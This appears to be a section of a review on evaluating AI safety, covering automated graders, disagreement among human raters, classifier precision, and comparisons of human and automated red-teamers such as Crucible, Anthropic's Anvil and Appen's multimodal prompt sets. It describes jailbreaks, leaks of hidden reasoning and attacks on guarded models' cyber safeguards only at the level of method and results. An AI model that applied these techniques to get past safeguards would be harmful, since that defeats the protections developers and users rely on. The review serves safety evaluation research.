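Many later studies use a general-purpose language model as the grader, with written criteria. In *Reading Scene States* (2026), GPT-4o-mini and three people judged 50 answers that an open-weight model had given to harmful requests. The grader agreed with the human majority on 46 of them (92%), with a kappa of 0.78. It counted 36 answers (72%) as harmful and the majority counted 40 (80%), so all four disagreements were answers that only the majority judged harmful. The sample is very small, but the grader was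 also more lenient than every individual annotator; they counted between 76% and 82% of the answers as harmful.

Graders can also make a system look worse than it is. For *Structured Visual Narratives Undermine Safety Alignment in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), people labelled 2,869 outputs and agreed with one another fairly well (kappa 0.751). The outputs included 1,435 responses to ten harmless prompts, of which people judged 3.1% harmful, 89.3% harmless answers and 7.6% refusals. A crude grader that counted every answer as a success for the attacker would have reported a 92% success rate on these prompts. The researchers therefore want graders to distinguish refusals, harmless answers and real harm.

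### What the grader has to work with

*EviSafe* (2026), the study with the highest kappa, did not show the grader any pictures. The grader, GPT-5.4, received each model's output and a reference annotation describing the evidence in the picture and the correct decision. In a blind audit of 200 records, it agreed with human annotators on 92.5% of decisions, with a kappa of 0.89. Agreement was lower on where the risk came from (0.83) and on the details of the evidence (0.78). This can be a sound way to grade a fixed benchmark, but there is no reference annotation for a picture that a red-teamer has just thought of.

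Some researchers still prefer human judges. Röttger, Attanasio and colleagues (2025), in *MSTS*, tested model graders on English answers to prompts whose text and image are harmful only in combination, and concluded that the graders were not yet reliable enough to replace people. *Multimodal Safety Evaluation of Vision-Language Models in Japanese* (2026) builds on their test suite and has people judge the answers on a finer scale than safe or unsafe. It also separately checks whether the model recognised what was in the picture, which is useful because a model that misreads a dangerous picture may give a harmless answer by accident.

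Some graders give too little weight to the picture. In VLSU, models' labels for a text-picture pair agreed more with their labels for the text alone than with their labels for the picture alone. When the pair label was correct, its kappa with the text label was 0.576. Its kappa with the picture label was between 0.37 and 0.39, whether or not the pair label was correct. A grader like this is most likely to miss a harmful picture paired with mild text.

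Other graders cannot assess images for the harm in question. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes a free moderation classifier that accepts both text and images but assesses images in only six of its 13 categories. It checks only text for hate, harassment and sexual content involving minors. The published accuracy table also covers only text, so a researcher who used the classifier to grade generated images would have to measure its error rate on them.

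### How much people disagree

In the Adversarial Nibbler competition, participants and the professional raters who checked their reports disagreed far more about bias than about sexual content. Participants labelled 821 pictures as sexually explicit, and at least three of the five raters applied that label to 769. Participants reported 407 pictures for stereotypes and bias, but at least three raters agreed on only three of those pictures. Quaye and colleagues attribute this to differences in background and experience, and acknowledge that the raters were probably much less diverse than the participants. An automated grader trained to match those raters would have dismissed nearly every report of bias.

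For *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), Rastogi, Teh and colleagues asked a much broader group of people to rate 1,000 of the competition's prompt-picture pairs. The 637 raters came from 30 groups defined by gender, age and ethnicity, and each pair received 20 to 30 or more ratings. The resulting dataset, DIVE, contains 31,980 ratings on a five-point scale from "not at all harmful" to "completely harmful". Overall reliability was only 0.24, on a scale interpreted like kappa's. The researchers had deliberately chosen pairs on which trained raters disagreed, so people would probably agree more about a random sample.

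The average differences between groups were real but small. The probability that a woman would give the higher harm score when compared with a man was 0.55, where 0.5 would mean no difference. It was 0.57 for Black raters compared with White raters, and 0.503 for the youngest compared with the oldest. The gaps by gender and ethnicity narrowed when people rated how harmful others would find the picture.

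Grouping raters by age as well as race showed a larger difference. Black raters aged 18 to 27 agreed with each other 1.39 times as much as they agreed with everyone else, compared with 1.12 times for Black raters as a whole. Even so, overall agreement was so low that members of this group must often have disagreed with each other. One person from each group would therefore not be enough to represent it.

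People disagree much less when they apply a detailed policy. For *Guarding with Judgment* (2026), two annotators went through 27,819 requests and candidate answers and decided whether a safety system should allow, warn, review or refuse. They agreed 85.5% of the time. An independent model assessment differed from them in 932 of the 23,787 cases where they agreed, or 3.9%. Cases on which two people agree tend to be easy, and in nearly two-thirds of these both chose to allow, so the low rate doesn't show that the model was more reliable than either person.

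### Which people a grader should match

If a developer wants to know how often a system breaks the developer's own policy, the grader should match trained people applying that policy. Disagreement among those people is partly a sign of unclear rules, and discussion or a third opinion may settle it. Some disagreement remains even among experts. In VLSU, individual annotators had an F1 score of 91% against the majority label, and that figure is somewhat inflated because each annotator's own vote helps decide the majority.

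Matching the majority is much harder to defend when the question is whether a picture will hurt or offend people. Suppose 24 out of 30 raters call a picture harmless and six call it completely harmful. If the six have nothing in common, they may have unusual opinions or have misread the picture. If they all belong to the group it depicts, they may have recognised an insult that the other 24 missed. The majority label is "safe" in both cases. A red-teamer from that group would report the picture, while a grader trained on majority labels would count it as harmless. The automated score and the red-team finding would then conflict because two groups of people disagree about what is harmful, rather than about the system.

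Rastogi and colleagues argue for pluralistic alignment, which means building systems that can represent and adapt to several points of view. A grader built this way would predict how different groups would rate a picture and report all of those predictions. That seems clearly better than hiding the disagreement in an average. But the developer still has to decide whether to block the picture, and no dataset can determine how many people must object before it is blocked, or whether objections from the people depicted should count for more.

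### Precision on a test set and in live traffic

Sometimes almost everyone agrees on what counts as a violation, but violations are extremely rare. In November, OpenAI (2026) published a model card for a classifier that detects images of child sexual abuse. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) calls it the first model card for a classifier of this kind. ROOST has a stake in the classifier because its free safety software includes it. ROOST credits the card with explaining why precision on a test set can differ greatly from precision in real traffic.

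Precision is the share of flagged images that really are violations. If $p$ is the share of all images that are violations, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{sensitivity} \times p}{\text{sensitivity} \times p + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - p)}$$

A hypothetical classifier with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.9% has a precision of 99.9% on a test set in which half of the images are violations. If it checks a million uploads, of which 100 are violations, it catches 90 of them but also flags about 1,000 harmless images. Its precision falls to 8%, even though its sensitivity and specificity are unchanged. Raising its threshold would produce fewer false alarms but miss more violations.

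According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), OpenAI estimated from user uploads that its new classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding roughly as many abusive ones. That would nearly double precision, the share of flagged images that are abusive.

The companies that tried the classifier early measured its results differently. At fal, which hosts generative models, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse material. At invideo AI, which makes a video generator, one in four flagged cases led to a ban. The first figure covers only high-confidence flags, and the second also depends on when the company chooses to ban someone. Another platform could not safely assume that it would get either result.

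People who review flags also never see the images that the classifier missed. To measure those misses, OpenAI needed a test set with known labels, so it worked with the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children to get access to data from past cases. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) highlight the results by race in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*. The classifier detected 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other groups, so its miss rate for Black children was two and a half to four times as high. Rodriguez and colleagues note that this matters for real children only if the test set resembles real cases, but they expect similar gaps in competing classifiers, whose makers publish no such figures.

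Any safety score that depends on a grader could have the same problem. If the grader's sensitivity varies with who appears in the picture, correcting the score with one average sensitivity will underestimate harm to the group for which the grader misses harm most often.

### Consistency, scale and shared blind spots

Developers still have good reasons to use automated graders. Human labels are slow and expensive. The Adversarial Nibbler raters spent about five minutes on each example, or more than 600 hours in total for 1,518 pairs. DIVE paid each rater $22.50, or over $14,000 in total for 1,000 pairs. A developer cannot repeat this for every new version of a model. Graders can also reduce how much harmful material people have to look at. Rodriguez and colleagues mention the mental health risks to investigators who see large amounts of abuse.

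An unchanged automated grader also applies the same criteria to every version of a model. If its errors stay about the same, it can detect that one version is worse than the last even when its estimate of the absolute failure rate is wrong. A new team of human raters might produce an apparent change just by being stricter than the previous team. However, the grader's errors can also change from one model to the next, as in the earlier example of two image generators, which makes the comparison less reliable.

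A common way to make graders more reliable is to combine several judgements. OpenAI does this with a consensus of ten in its tests of image generators. Voting removes most random mistakes but doesn't correct consistent ones. Suppose a grader always misses the harm in 10% of harmful pictures and misses each of the others one time in ten. A single judgement misses 19% of the harmful pictures, while a majority vote over nine judgements misses 10.1%, nearly all of them pictures the grader always misses. Voting also makes the grader give almost the same verdict every time it runs, which a developer could easily mistake for accuracy.

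Taking a majority vote among automated graders can even reduce the share of harmful content they detect. Models in VLSU recognised only between 20% and 55% of the pairs that were harmful solely in combination. If three independent graders each recognise 40% of such pairs, a majority of them will recognise only 35%, and with nine graders the figure falls to 27%. A developer would most want a person's second opinion on these pairs.

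Using different models as judges instead of repeating one should help if they make different mistakes. In *Multi2AV-Safety* (2026), three human experts and three model judges rated 32,592 generated videos with sound. All three models gave the same verdict on 62.3% of the videos, and each pair agreed on between 71.7% and 77.2%. The models evidently judge differently, but the majority verdict was two votes to one on more than a third of the videos, so replacing one judge could have reversed many of those verdicts.

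Agreement statistics alone do not show whether judges share a blind spot, because judges that all miss the same harm also agree. *GuardTrace-VL* (2025) combines labels from three models and tries to check whether the models are independent by measuring how similar their outputs are. This test is imperfect, since two models can describe a picture in different words and overlook the same danger. Comparing the models' mistakes on human-labelled examples would be more informative. The paper also compares the consensus labels with those of human experts.

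Human judges can overlook the same harms as an automated grader. *Guarding with Judgment* sent a case to adjudication if its two annotators disagreed, or if they agreed with each other but the model's assessment differed. Using the model as a check in this way is sensible, and it sent 932 cases to adjudication that would have been considered settled on the annotators' agreement alone. In the other 22,855 cases on which the annotators agreed, the model agreed too, so there was no adjudication. If all three had overlooked the same harm, this procedure would have missed it. To find such harms, a new reviewer, preferably with a different background, would need to check a random sample of the cases that everyone had passed.

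## Human and automated attackers tested on the same systems

A grader can only judge the output that attackers elicit from a system, so a safety test also depends on how good its attackers are. Several groups have compared human and automated attackers on the same models, but almost all of these comparisons used only text. The closest equivalent for images is OpenAI's system card for GPT-4o's image generator, which reports scores on human-written and automated attack prompts side by side.

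Human attackers did better than automated ones in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, a 2024 study led by Scale AI, a data-labelling company. People tried to jailbreak defended language models, which means getting answers that the safeguards should have blocked. They succeeded on more than 70% of requests from HarmBench, the text benchmark described earlier. In previously published results, automated attacks on the same defences had single-digit success rates. But the people could hold a conversation over several turns, while each automated attack had only one, so it is hard to say how much of the gap came from human skill.

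### Thirty puzzles on one platform

By April 2025, automated attackers seemed to have overtaken human ones. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users to solve 30 text-only challenges on Crucible, a website run by Dreadnode. The researchers work for Dreadnode, which also sells tools for automated red teaming, so they have an interest in the result.

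In each challenge, the user tries to make a protected language model reveal a hidden string. Users can type into a chat window or write a program that sends the messages. The site checks each solution cryptographically, so nobody has to decide whether an output counts as harmful. This makes success much easier to measure than in most safety tests.

People who used software for all or part of a challenge solved it 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for people who typed everything themselves. Software alone had a success rate of 76.9%, and a mixture of software and typing had 63.1%. Automation was rare, appearing in only 347 of about 6,600 combinations of user and challenge. Here are the results for six of the challenges:

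| Challenge | Users | Users who automated | Manual success | Automated success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| whatistheflag | 394 | about 20 | 71% | 100% |
| probe | 107 | 5 | 17% | 80% |
| turtle | 87 | 4 | 8% | 75% |
| extractor | 831 | 15 | 33% | 27% |
| librarian | 82 | 4 | 41% | 25% |
| squeeze3 | 83 | 2 | 9% | 0% |

Manual users did better on only five of the 30 challenges, but one more automated success on each of those would have put automated attacks ahead on four and level on the fifth.

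Mulla and colleagues report that automation did best on puzzles that reward systematic search or pattern matching, while people sometimes did better on puzzles that call for creative reasoning. Yet on the search puzzles, people who succeeded by hand were typically 13 minutes faster than software. Software was 12 minutes faster on puzzles where the model was connected to something else, such as a database. Over all the challenges, the median time to a solution was 1.5 minutes by hand and 11.6 minutes with software. The paper gives the difference as 5.2 times, but the ratio of those medians is nearly eight. The researchers warn against reading much into these times, because few people will write a program for a puzzle they can solve by hand in five minutes.

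On the whole, users who automated their attacks did not choose easier challenges. Reweighting the manual results to match the mix of challenges they tried leaves the manual success rate at about 48%.

Persistence is a more likely explanation. The paper gives an average of 8 attempts per manual session and 472.5 per automated session. The second figure cannot be right for all 868 sessions classed as automated, because they would then contain nearly twice as many attempts as the whole dataset. The totals still imply about 72 attempts per automated session. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, whoever makes it, the chance of succeeding at least once is 8% with 8 attempts and 52% with 72.

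The method of sorting sessions also confounds automation with persistence. It began with rules that labelled any session of more than 1,000 requests as automated and any session of ten or fewer as manual. Someone who tried three times and lost interest therefore counts as a manual failure. People who can program may also be better at these puzzles. In the Crucible data, users with software solved more puzzles, but this doesn't establish that software is better than people at attacking.

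Mulla and colleagues recommend that people come up with ideas and leave the variations to software. This is plausible, but the users who combined manual work with software did worse than those who relied on software alone. The users who combined them may have turned to software only when they were stuck.

### From human testers to Anvil

Anthropic's comparison is more relevant to release decisions because it involves safeguards on commercial models. The company used to rely heavily on people to test these safeguards. The *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a public challenge in which people tried to get a system protected by classifiers to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Classifiers are models that monitor requests and answers and block dangerous ones. Anthropic was mainly looking for universal jailbreaks, strategies that work on most questions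 in a dangerous field.

Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, only four answered all eight. Each needed at least an estimated 33 hours, and the average was 50. In an earlier study, 405 invited testers spent more than 3,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak that gave about as much detail as an unguarded model. Anthropic cautions that it later deployed different classifiers, which might be less robust. Human testing was still central in January 2026, when *Constitutional Classifiers++* reported over 1,700 hours of it on a newer system, again without a universal jailbreak.

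In February 2026, Anthropic set itself the goal of finding jailbreaks at least as well as the combined participants in its bug bounties, which pay outsiders to report jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) announced in October that an automated system called Anvil had achieved this. Anvil runs many copies of Anthropic's model Claude in parallel, and each adjusts its requests based on the replies it gets.

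In 23 of 24 comparisons, Anvil found something more severe than the best human submission, and in the other it found something equally severe. Anthropic made one comparison for each pairing of eight questions with three generations of its biological-weapons classifiers. The questions came from bounties that ran on those classifiers between April 20 and September 11, 2026.

Only the best finding counted, so Anvil could have won 23 of the 24 pairs while failing on almost every individual attempt. The 96% is therefore the share of pairs won, not an attack success rate. The pairs are also far from independent, because the same eight questions recur against related classifiers and one good strategy could win several pairs.

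The best submission from all the participants did not always set a high standard. 智东西's *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), a Chinese news report on Anthropic's technical account, describes one bounty in which testers spent 430 hours over more than seven weeks. They found a severe jailbreak for one of the eight questions and weaker ones for three others, so Anvil had no human result to beat on the other four. Anvil also found serious weaknesses where hundreds of hours of human work had not.

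Anthropic concluded that Anvil's findings were "more substantial in aggregate" than those from the bounties, which was the criterion it had set. Anthropic chose the questions, ran Anvil and judged the outcome itself, so an independent repeat would be valuable.

The company also tested Anvil against outside experts on two other problems. One was getting guarded models to carry out cyberattacks in a simulated environment, and the other was getting models to reveal private reasoning that Anthropic hides from users. The figures, as 智东西 reports them, are:

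| Test | People | Anvil |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | In one bounty, severe jailbreaks for 1 of 8 questions in 430 hours | More severe findings in 23 of 24 pairs, within 24 to 48 hours |
| Cyberattacks | 11 reported successes in 22 combinations of task and model; Anthropic accepted 2 | Successes in all 24 combinations, the first in 0.5 to 3.5 hours |
| Hidden reasoning | First substantial leak after about 102,200 requests | First substantial leak after 435 requests |

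The experts' cyberattack score fell from 11 to 2 because Anthropic counted an attack as a success only if the guarded model did all the work. In the other nine cases, the experts used a second model with weaker safeguards, or none, to write or run some of the code. Anthropic's rule is a reasonable way to test the guarded model's safeguards, but a real attacker has no reason to follow it. If those nine cases count, the experts broke half of the combinations they tried.

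In the hidden-reasoning test, Anvil reportedly needed only 1/235 as many requests as the human experts. The experts sent their 102,200 requests in a little over 27 hours, or roughly one a second. That is too fast to type, so they must have been using software too. The test therefore compared experts using ordinary scripts with a system that could reason about each reply. The worst leaks the two sides found were about equally severe.

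People did better than Anvil in one respect, the range of strategies they used. Anthropic sampled the attack records from its biological-weapons tests and had Claude sort them into 54 types of strategy. People had used 48 of these and Anvil 36, with 30 in common. But Anvil's average severity score was higher on 21 of the 30 shared strategies, and among the strategies that only one side used, the median score was 0.65 for Anvil and 0.38 for people. The capture-recapture formula would put the total at about 58 types, including those neither side used, but it assumes the two sides were independent, which they hardly were, since Anthropic's researchers can give Anvil strategies to start from. The count of 54 also depends on how Claude divided up the strategies.

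Results for one automated attacker are weak evidence of how the next will perform. With a similar budget, Anvil completed 118 of 124 cyberattack tasks and Anthropic's previous best system completed 75. Anvil also gets better as the Claude model behind it improves, so the human victories of 2024 don't reliably predict what would happen now.

智东西 also gives figures that show how misleading a fixed test can be. As Anthropic improved its protection for hidden reasoning, the share of attacks in a fixed set that got past it fell almost eightyfold, from 31.5% to 0.4%. But Anvil, which can adapt, needed only about three times as many requests. The number needed for half of its sessions to produce a substantial leak rose from 2,631 to 9,003 on one model and from 1,254 to 3,764 on another. In real traffic, the success rate of attempts to extract the reasoning fell from 18.6% to 8.1% on one model and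 from 33.8% to zero on another, although Anthropic had made other improvements at the same time.

### Budgets, access and judges

A fair comparison would give human and automated attackers equal budgets, but it isn't obvious whether to equalise hours, requests or spending. With equal hours, software has an enormous advantage because it can run many copies at once. Equal requests remove that advantage, but they favour a person who thinks for ten minutes before each message, because that time isn't counted. Equal spending may be the most useful choice for someone deciding what to buy. Anthropic compared the two at equal numbers of requests on the biological-weapons questions, and Anvil's findings were still more severe on average, so parallel running cannot explain the whole result.

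Elapsed time also matters. Attackers may have weeks or months after a release to look for weaknesses, while the developer may have only days or hours before it. A seven-week bounty is of little use on that schedule, however good its participants are.

Human and automated attackers can also differ in access. Anvil has tools for probing the classifiers' scores, which ordinary users can't see. If bounty participants lacked those tools, some of Anvil's lead came from better information. Anvil also needs an attacking model without the usual safeguards, which blocked up to 97% of sessions when Anthropic switched them on for the attacker. An outsider building the same system from a commercial Claude model would therefore have much more trouble than Anthropic did.

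Human testers may also stop once an answer reaches the passing score, as they did in the 2025 chemical-weapons challenge. On the first question, the passing score was 4 and successful jailbreaks averaged 4.2, compared with 6.8 for a model without safeguards. Anthropic says that stopping early probably explains much of this difference. Comparing attackers by severity would have understated these testers' ability, especially against automated attackers set to continue past that score.

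The judge is another problem. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), which ran automated attacks on two Anthropic models, warns that test pipelines with a single machine judge over-report attack success. More attempts make this worse. If an image generator never produces anything harmful but its grader wrongly flags 1% of pictures, eight attempts have an 8% chance of at least one false success, and 72 attempts have a 52% chance. An attacker that learns from the grader's verdicts could produce false successes even more often by moving towards the kinds of pictures the grader wrongly flags. Crucible avoids this because a hidden string is either right or wrong. A contest on image generators would need people to check every claimed success, ideally without knowing which side had produced it.

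### Whether automation can extend the threat model

All of these contests gave people and software a fixed target, such as a hidden string or eight questions. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (Gaikwad, 2026) argues that they therefore cannot show that human testers are no longer needed. Automation may well be better at searching for the harms on a list, but the contests did not test whether people or software are better at noticing harms the list omits.

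A threat model reflects the people who wrote it, who at present are mostly English speakers with American or British law in mind. Tests based on it will rarely reveal harms that they left out. Running more automated tests from the same list will not help, because noticing a missing harm usually requires familiarity with the place where it occurs.

Gaikwad gives examples from other fields. For about two decades, academic cryptographers judged systems by the security of their mathematics. Then a 1993 survey of cash machine fraud found that nearly all of it came from implementation faults, deployment mistakes and human procedures that criminals could exploit. Makers of pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen through the skin, calibrated them mostly on light-skinned people. A 2020 study found that the devices missed dangerously low oxygen nearly three times as often in Black patients as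 in white patients. In both cases the original tests were sound for what they covered, but better versions of the same tests would not have found the problem.

Developers can learn about missing harms after release and add them to the list. Gaikwad accepts that this helps, but points out that public databases of AI incidents draw mostly on English-language news. Updating the list faster won't help victims who cannot get a harm reported there.

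Gaikwad also ran a small text-only test on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Meta. The test used 75 HarmBench requests in English and in machine translations into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. An even smaller model, Llama-Guard-3-1B, labelled the answers. It flagged none of the 75 answers to English requests and 35 of the 375 answers to translated ones (9.3%). Requests set in a longer context accounted for 24 of the 35.

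The 375 prompts are 75 prompts translated five times, so they are not independent. But the difference does not depend on pooling the languages. Tagalog had the fewest failures, five, and all of them were on requests that caused no failures in English. If Tagalog and English were equally risky, all five would occur in Tagalog only one time in 32.

The unchecked grader is a more serious weakness. If it wrongly flagged about 9% of harmless non-English answers, that alone could produce the whole result. Gaikwad acknowledges this for Yoruba, where no speaker of the language had checked the flagged answers. Checking all 35 flagged answers across the languages would take little work. Poor translation could also have changed what some of the requests asked for.

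Even if every label is correct, the test supports only part of the argument. It shows that an English benchmark can miss failures in other languages. The requests came from an existing list, a program translated them, and the whole process took about two hours on a laptop. Once someone had thought of adding languages, automation found the failures without help from a Yoruba or Bengali speaker. The test does not compare what people and software would each add to the list on their own.

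That comparison matters much more now that models can propose categories. Gaikwad says the argument would fail if an automated attacker confined to an English-centred list found culturally specific harms as often as people from those cultures did. But a developer can also ask a model what the list leaves out, and a model trained on text from all over the world might name local scams, insults or symbols the developer has never heard of.

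*Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character* (Rahn, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that searches for categories of ordinary user requests that lead a model to break its character specification, a written description of how it should behave. The method can therefore find situations that its designers did not anticipate. However, the specification still determines what counts as a failure, so a harm that its writers never considered could go unnoticed. Anvil had the same limit. It found six types of strategy that people had not used, but Anthropic had chosen the eight questions it was answering.

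It therefore seems that software can extend a threat model, but people who know the setting are needed to decide which proposed harms are real. Participants in the exercise described earlier pointed out that a picture of a cat's eye might offend people in Nigeria. A model could have generated the same example, but it could just as easily have generated many symbols that offend nobody. Sorting them requires people who would recognise the offence, and the low agreement among raters suggests that even they would often disagree.

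An experiment could test how far models can replace people in finding new harms. Researchers would give residents of a country and a frontier model the same open brief and budget, and ask both to find harms missing from a benchmark. A separate group of residents would then judge the findings without knowing who produced them. This would measure what Gaikwad calls threat-model expansion, which he wants evaluators to report separately from how efficiently an attacker searches a fixed list. If the model did as well as the residents, there would be little reason left to use people to propose new harms.

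### How the brief affects each side

The outcome of such an experiment would depend partly on its instructions. In their review of 38 human exercises and 190 automated methods, Feffer and colleagues found that people and software usually get quite different instructions. Those for people tend to begin with an objective, may suggest topics, and often list things that testers must not do. Software tends to be assigned a role and a goal, and is often told that ethical limits do not apply. Time limits in the human exercises ranged from thirty minutes to two weeks. Two tests of the same system for the same harm can therefore differ greatly.

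These differences could easily affect a contest. In the simulations described earlier, examples helped the attackers, definitions of harm hindered them, and short and long briefs worked better than medium-length ones. If people react to briefs as the simulated attackers did, software given a short command with examples might beat people given a medium-length policy full of definitions, partly because of how the briefs were written.

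For automated attackers, at least, the effect of the brief persists. Attack prompts written directly from the brief failed, so Feffer and colleagues used an automated procedure to revise them repeatedly. The wording of the brief still predicted how often the revised prompts succeeded. They found the same patterns with a frontier model as both attacker and target, which suggests that the patterns are not just a weakness of small models.

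Giving both sides the same brief removes this confound, but whoever wrote the brief still influences the result. Anthropic's comparison used the same eight questions for people and for Anvil, which makes the result easier to interpret, but neither side could get credit for finding a more important question outside those eight. A very broad brief would allow such discoveries, but the two sides might then look for different harms, in which case a single success rate could not compare them.

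Feffer and colleagues want evaluators to publish their red-teaming instructions with their results. Some already do, some withhold the instructions to prevent misuse, and others mention red teaming without describing the instructions. Without them, readers cannot tell whether two red teams disagreed about a system or were looking for different things.

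## Human red-team prompts reused as fixed tests

Developers can't hold a seven-week contest for every new version of a model, but they can save the prompts people wrote and rerun them at almost no cost. OpenAI builds some of its tests for image generators from red-team conversations. Outside researchers reuse human attacks too. Kaiyom and colleagues chose five text-only benchmarks for HELM Safety, and one of them, AnthropicRedTeam, comes from conversations in which people attacked an early Anthropic model.

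### From a conversation to a test

Suppose a red-teamer needs six messages to get an image generator to produce a forged photograph of a politician. To reuse this finding as a test for a new model, the developer saves the messages, any uploaded pictures and the system's replies, and then decides how much of the conversation to replay. Sending only the sixth message is simple, but the first five may be the reason it worked. Replaying everything, including the old replies, preserves the build-up, but the new model then appears to have already agreed to things it might have refused. The developer could also send the six messages one at a time and let the new model answer each, but once an answer differs from the original, the later messages may no longer fit the conversation.

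The developer then runs the test, preferably several times, and grades the output. The red-teamer could see that the forgery would fool people, but a grader needs that judgement written down as a criterion. With a careless criterion, such as "any picture of the politician", the grader would count harmless caricatures as failures.

Reusing human red-team prompts as a fixed test mainly loses the tester's ability to adapt. If the new model refuses the second message, a person would try something else, but a script sends the next message as written. A safe result therefore shows only that this one attack failed. A harmful result is stronger evidence, because the model failed even though nobody had adapted the attack to it.

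Saved findings can also make a model seem to improve when it hasn't. Suppose a red team saves 100 prompts that each produced harmful output, though each does so only 30% of the time. If the developer reruns them on the same model, about 30 will succeed, so the success rate falls from 100% to 30%. Running the prompts on both the old and new models avoids this mistake, but the comparison still somewhat favours the new model, because the testers found the old model's weaknesses and the new one may have others.

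### Appen's 726 prompts

Appen has tested multimodal chat models with a fixed set of prompts written by human red teamers. The company sells training and evaluation data to AI developers, so it has a commercial interest in showing that such tests are needed. For *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models*, Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2025) recruited 26 experienced red teamers, who wrote 363 prompts with an image and a text-only equivalent of each. Of the 726 prompts, 334 concerned illegal activity, 256 unethical behaviour and 136 disinformation.

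In May and June 2025, they sent the prompts to four models, partly through Appen's own commercial platform. Seventeen annotators, who did not know which model had written a reply, rated the replies from 1 (not at all harmful) to 5 (extremely harmful). Appen later sent the same prompts to the successors of those models, and 12 annotators rated the new replies. The two rounds produced 5,808 replies and 82,256 ratings. These are the attack success rates in the appendix to the second round:

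| Model | All prompts | With an image | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 19% | 9% | 30% |
| GPT-5, its successor | 27% | 27% | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 (Anthropic) | 9% | 5% | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, its successor | 19% | 19% | 20% |
| Pixtral 12B (Mistral) | 62% | 61% | 63% |
| Pixtral Large, its successor | 55% | 50% | 60% |
| Qwen VL Plus (Alibaba) | 39% | 47% | 31% |
| Qwen Omni, its successor | 34% | 35% | 33% |

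Ford and colleagues define "attack success rate" as the share of prompts that drew at least one harmful response, but their figures match the share of individual ratings above "not at all harmful", which makes the name a little misleading. If four of 16 annotators call a reply mildly harmful and the rest call it harmless, that reply counts as a quarter of a success.

In the first round, testers could revise and resubmit a prompt that a model had refused, but they did not revise prompts for the successor models. The lower rates for the newer Pixtral and Qwen models may therefore be partly due to prompts that were better suited to their predecessors. The higher rates for the newer GPT and Claude models are harder to explain this way, since unrevised prompts should have lowered their rates too.

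Appen's write-up of the second round contradicts its own appendix in several places. The main text says that text-only prompts did more harm on every first-round model, but most of its rates for individual models show the opposite. It gives success rates of 72% for image prompts and 63% for text on Pixtral 12B, 36% and 32% on Qwen VL Plus, and 6.7% and 4.3% on GPT-4o. According to the appendix, text-only prompts did more harm on three of the four models, and image prompts did more on Qwen VL Plus. Some of the main text's rates probably come from a statistical model in the first study, which estimated 71.5% for Pixtral 12B and 6.7% for GPT-4o with both kinds of prompt combined.

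The reported changes for GPT have the same problem. Appen reports a rise of 18 points for image prompts and a fall of four for text-only prompts. These figures match the appendix, but the rates in the main text give rises of about 21 and 22 points. The appendix is more reliable because its rates nearly always match the counts of ratings. The exception is Claude Sonnet 3.5, whose counts give 11%, as in the first study, instead of 9%. Claude's overall rate therefore rose by eight or nine points, slightly less than the ten that Appen reports.

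These results do not show that images are generally less dangerous than text. In 211 of the 363 image prompts, the image was harmless and the wording was harmful, so the image may have added little. Only 63 paired a harmful image with harmless text. The two versions of a prompt could also differ in difficulty. For example, one pair asked for a pop star's home address. The text version named the star, but the image version showed a photograph, so a model that could not identify the person could not look up the address. All the prompts were single messages in American English, and all the images were still.

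### Refusals and mild harm

Appen counted refusals as "not at all harmful", but annotators also flagged replies in which the model simply declined to engage. The third column below shows the results recalculated without the ratings flagged as refusals. The last column includes every rating but counts only moderate harm or worse.

| Model | Flagged as refusals | Harmful, leaving out refusals | Moderately harmful or worse |
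|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63% | 52% | 15% |
| GPT-5 | 0.4% | 27% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 13% | 12% | 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1% | 19% | 8% |
| Pixtral 12B | 2% | 64% | 53% |
| Pixtral Large | 1% | 55% | 43% |
| Qwen VL Plus | 31% | 56% | 31% |
| Qwen Omni | 40% | 56% | 27% |

GPT-5 had a higher attack success rate than GPT-4o, but both recalculations ranked GPT-5 as safer. GPT-4o's rate was low mainly because it refused so often, and about half the ratings of its other replies were harmful. Its estimated probability of refusing was 83% for image prompts and 40% for text-only prompts, which probably explains most of the gap between its success rates on the two prompt types. GPT-5 almost never gave a flat refusal. Its replies drew many more "mildly harmful" ratings than GPT-4o's (14% vs. 4%) and slightly more "moderately harmful" ones (7% vs. 6%), but far fewer "extremely harmful"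 ones (1% vs. 5%).

Appen describes "mildly harmful" as a minor, negligible impact, and annotators disagreed most often about whether a reply was mildly harmful or not harmful. The two rounds seem to have had no annotators in common, since the statistical analysis lists 29 participants, the sum of 17 and 12. A stricter second group could explain some of the rise in mild ratings, but not all of it, because mild ratings became slightly less common for Qwen. Appen could have separated the effect of changing models from the effect of changing annotators by having the second group rate a sample of the old replies.

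The rise for Claude is better supported. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did worse than Claude Sonnet 3.5 on every measure, although each was the safest model in its round on all three measures of harm. Appen attributes their low rates to frequent refusals, but its own counts do not support this. GPT-4o and Qwen VL Plus both refused more than Claude Sonnet 3.5, and Qwen Omni refused far more than Claude Sonnet 4.5. But the flag may have missed some refusals, since more than half of the annotators' disagreements about Claude Sonnet 3.5 were about whether a reply was a refusal or a harmless answer.

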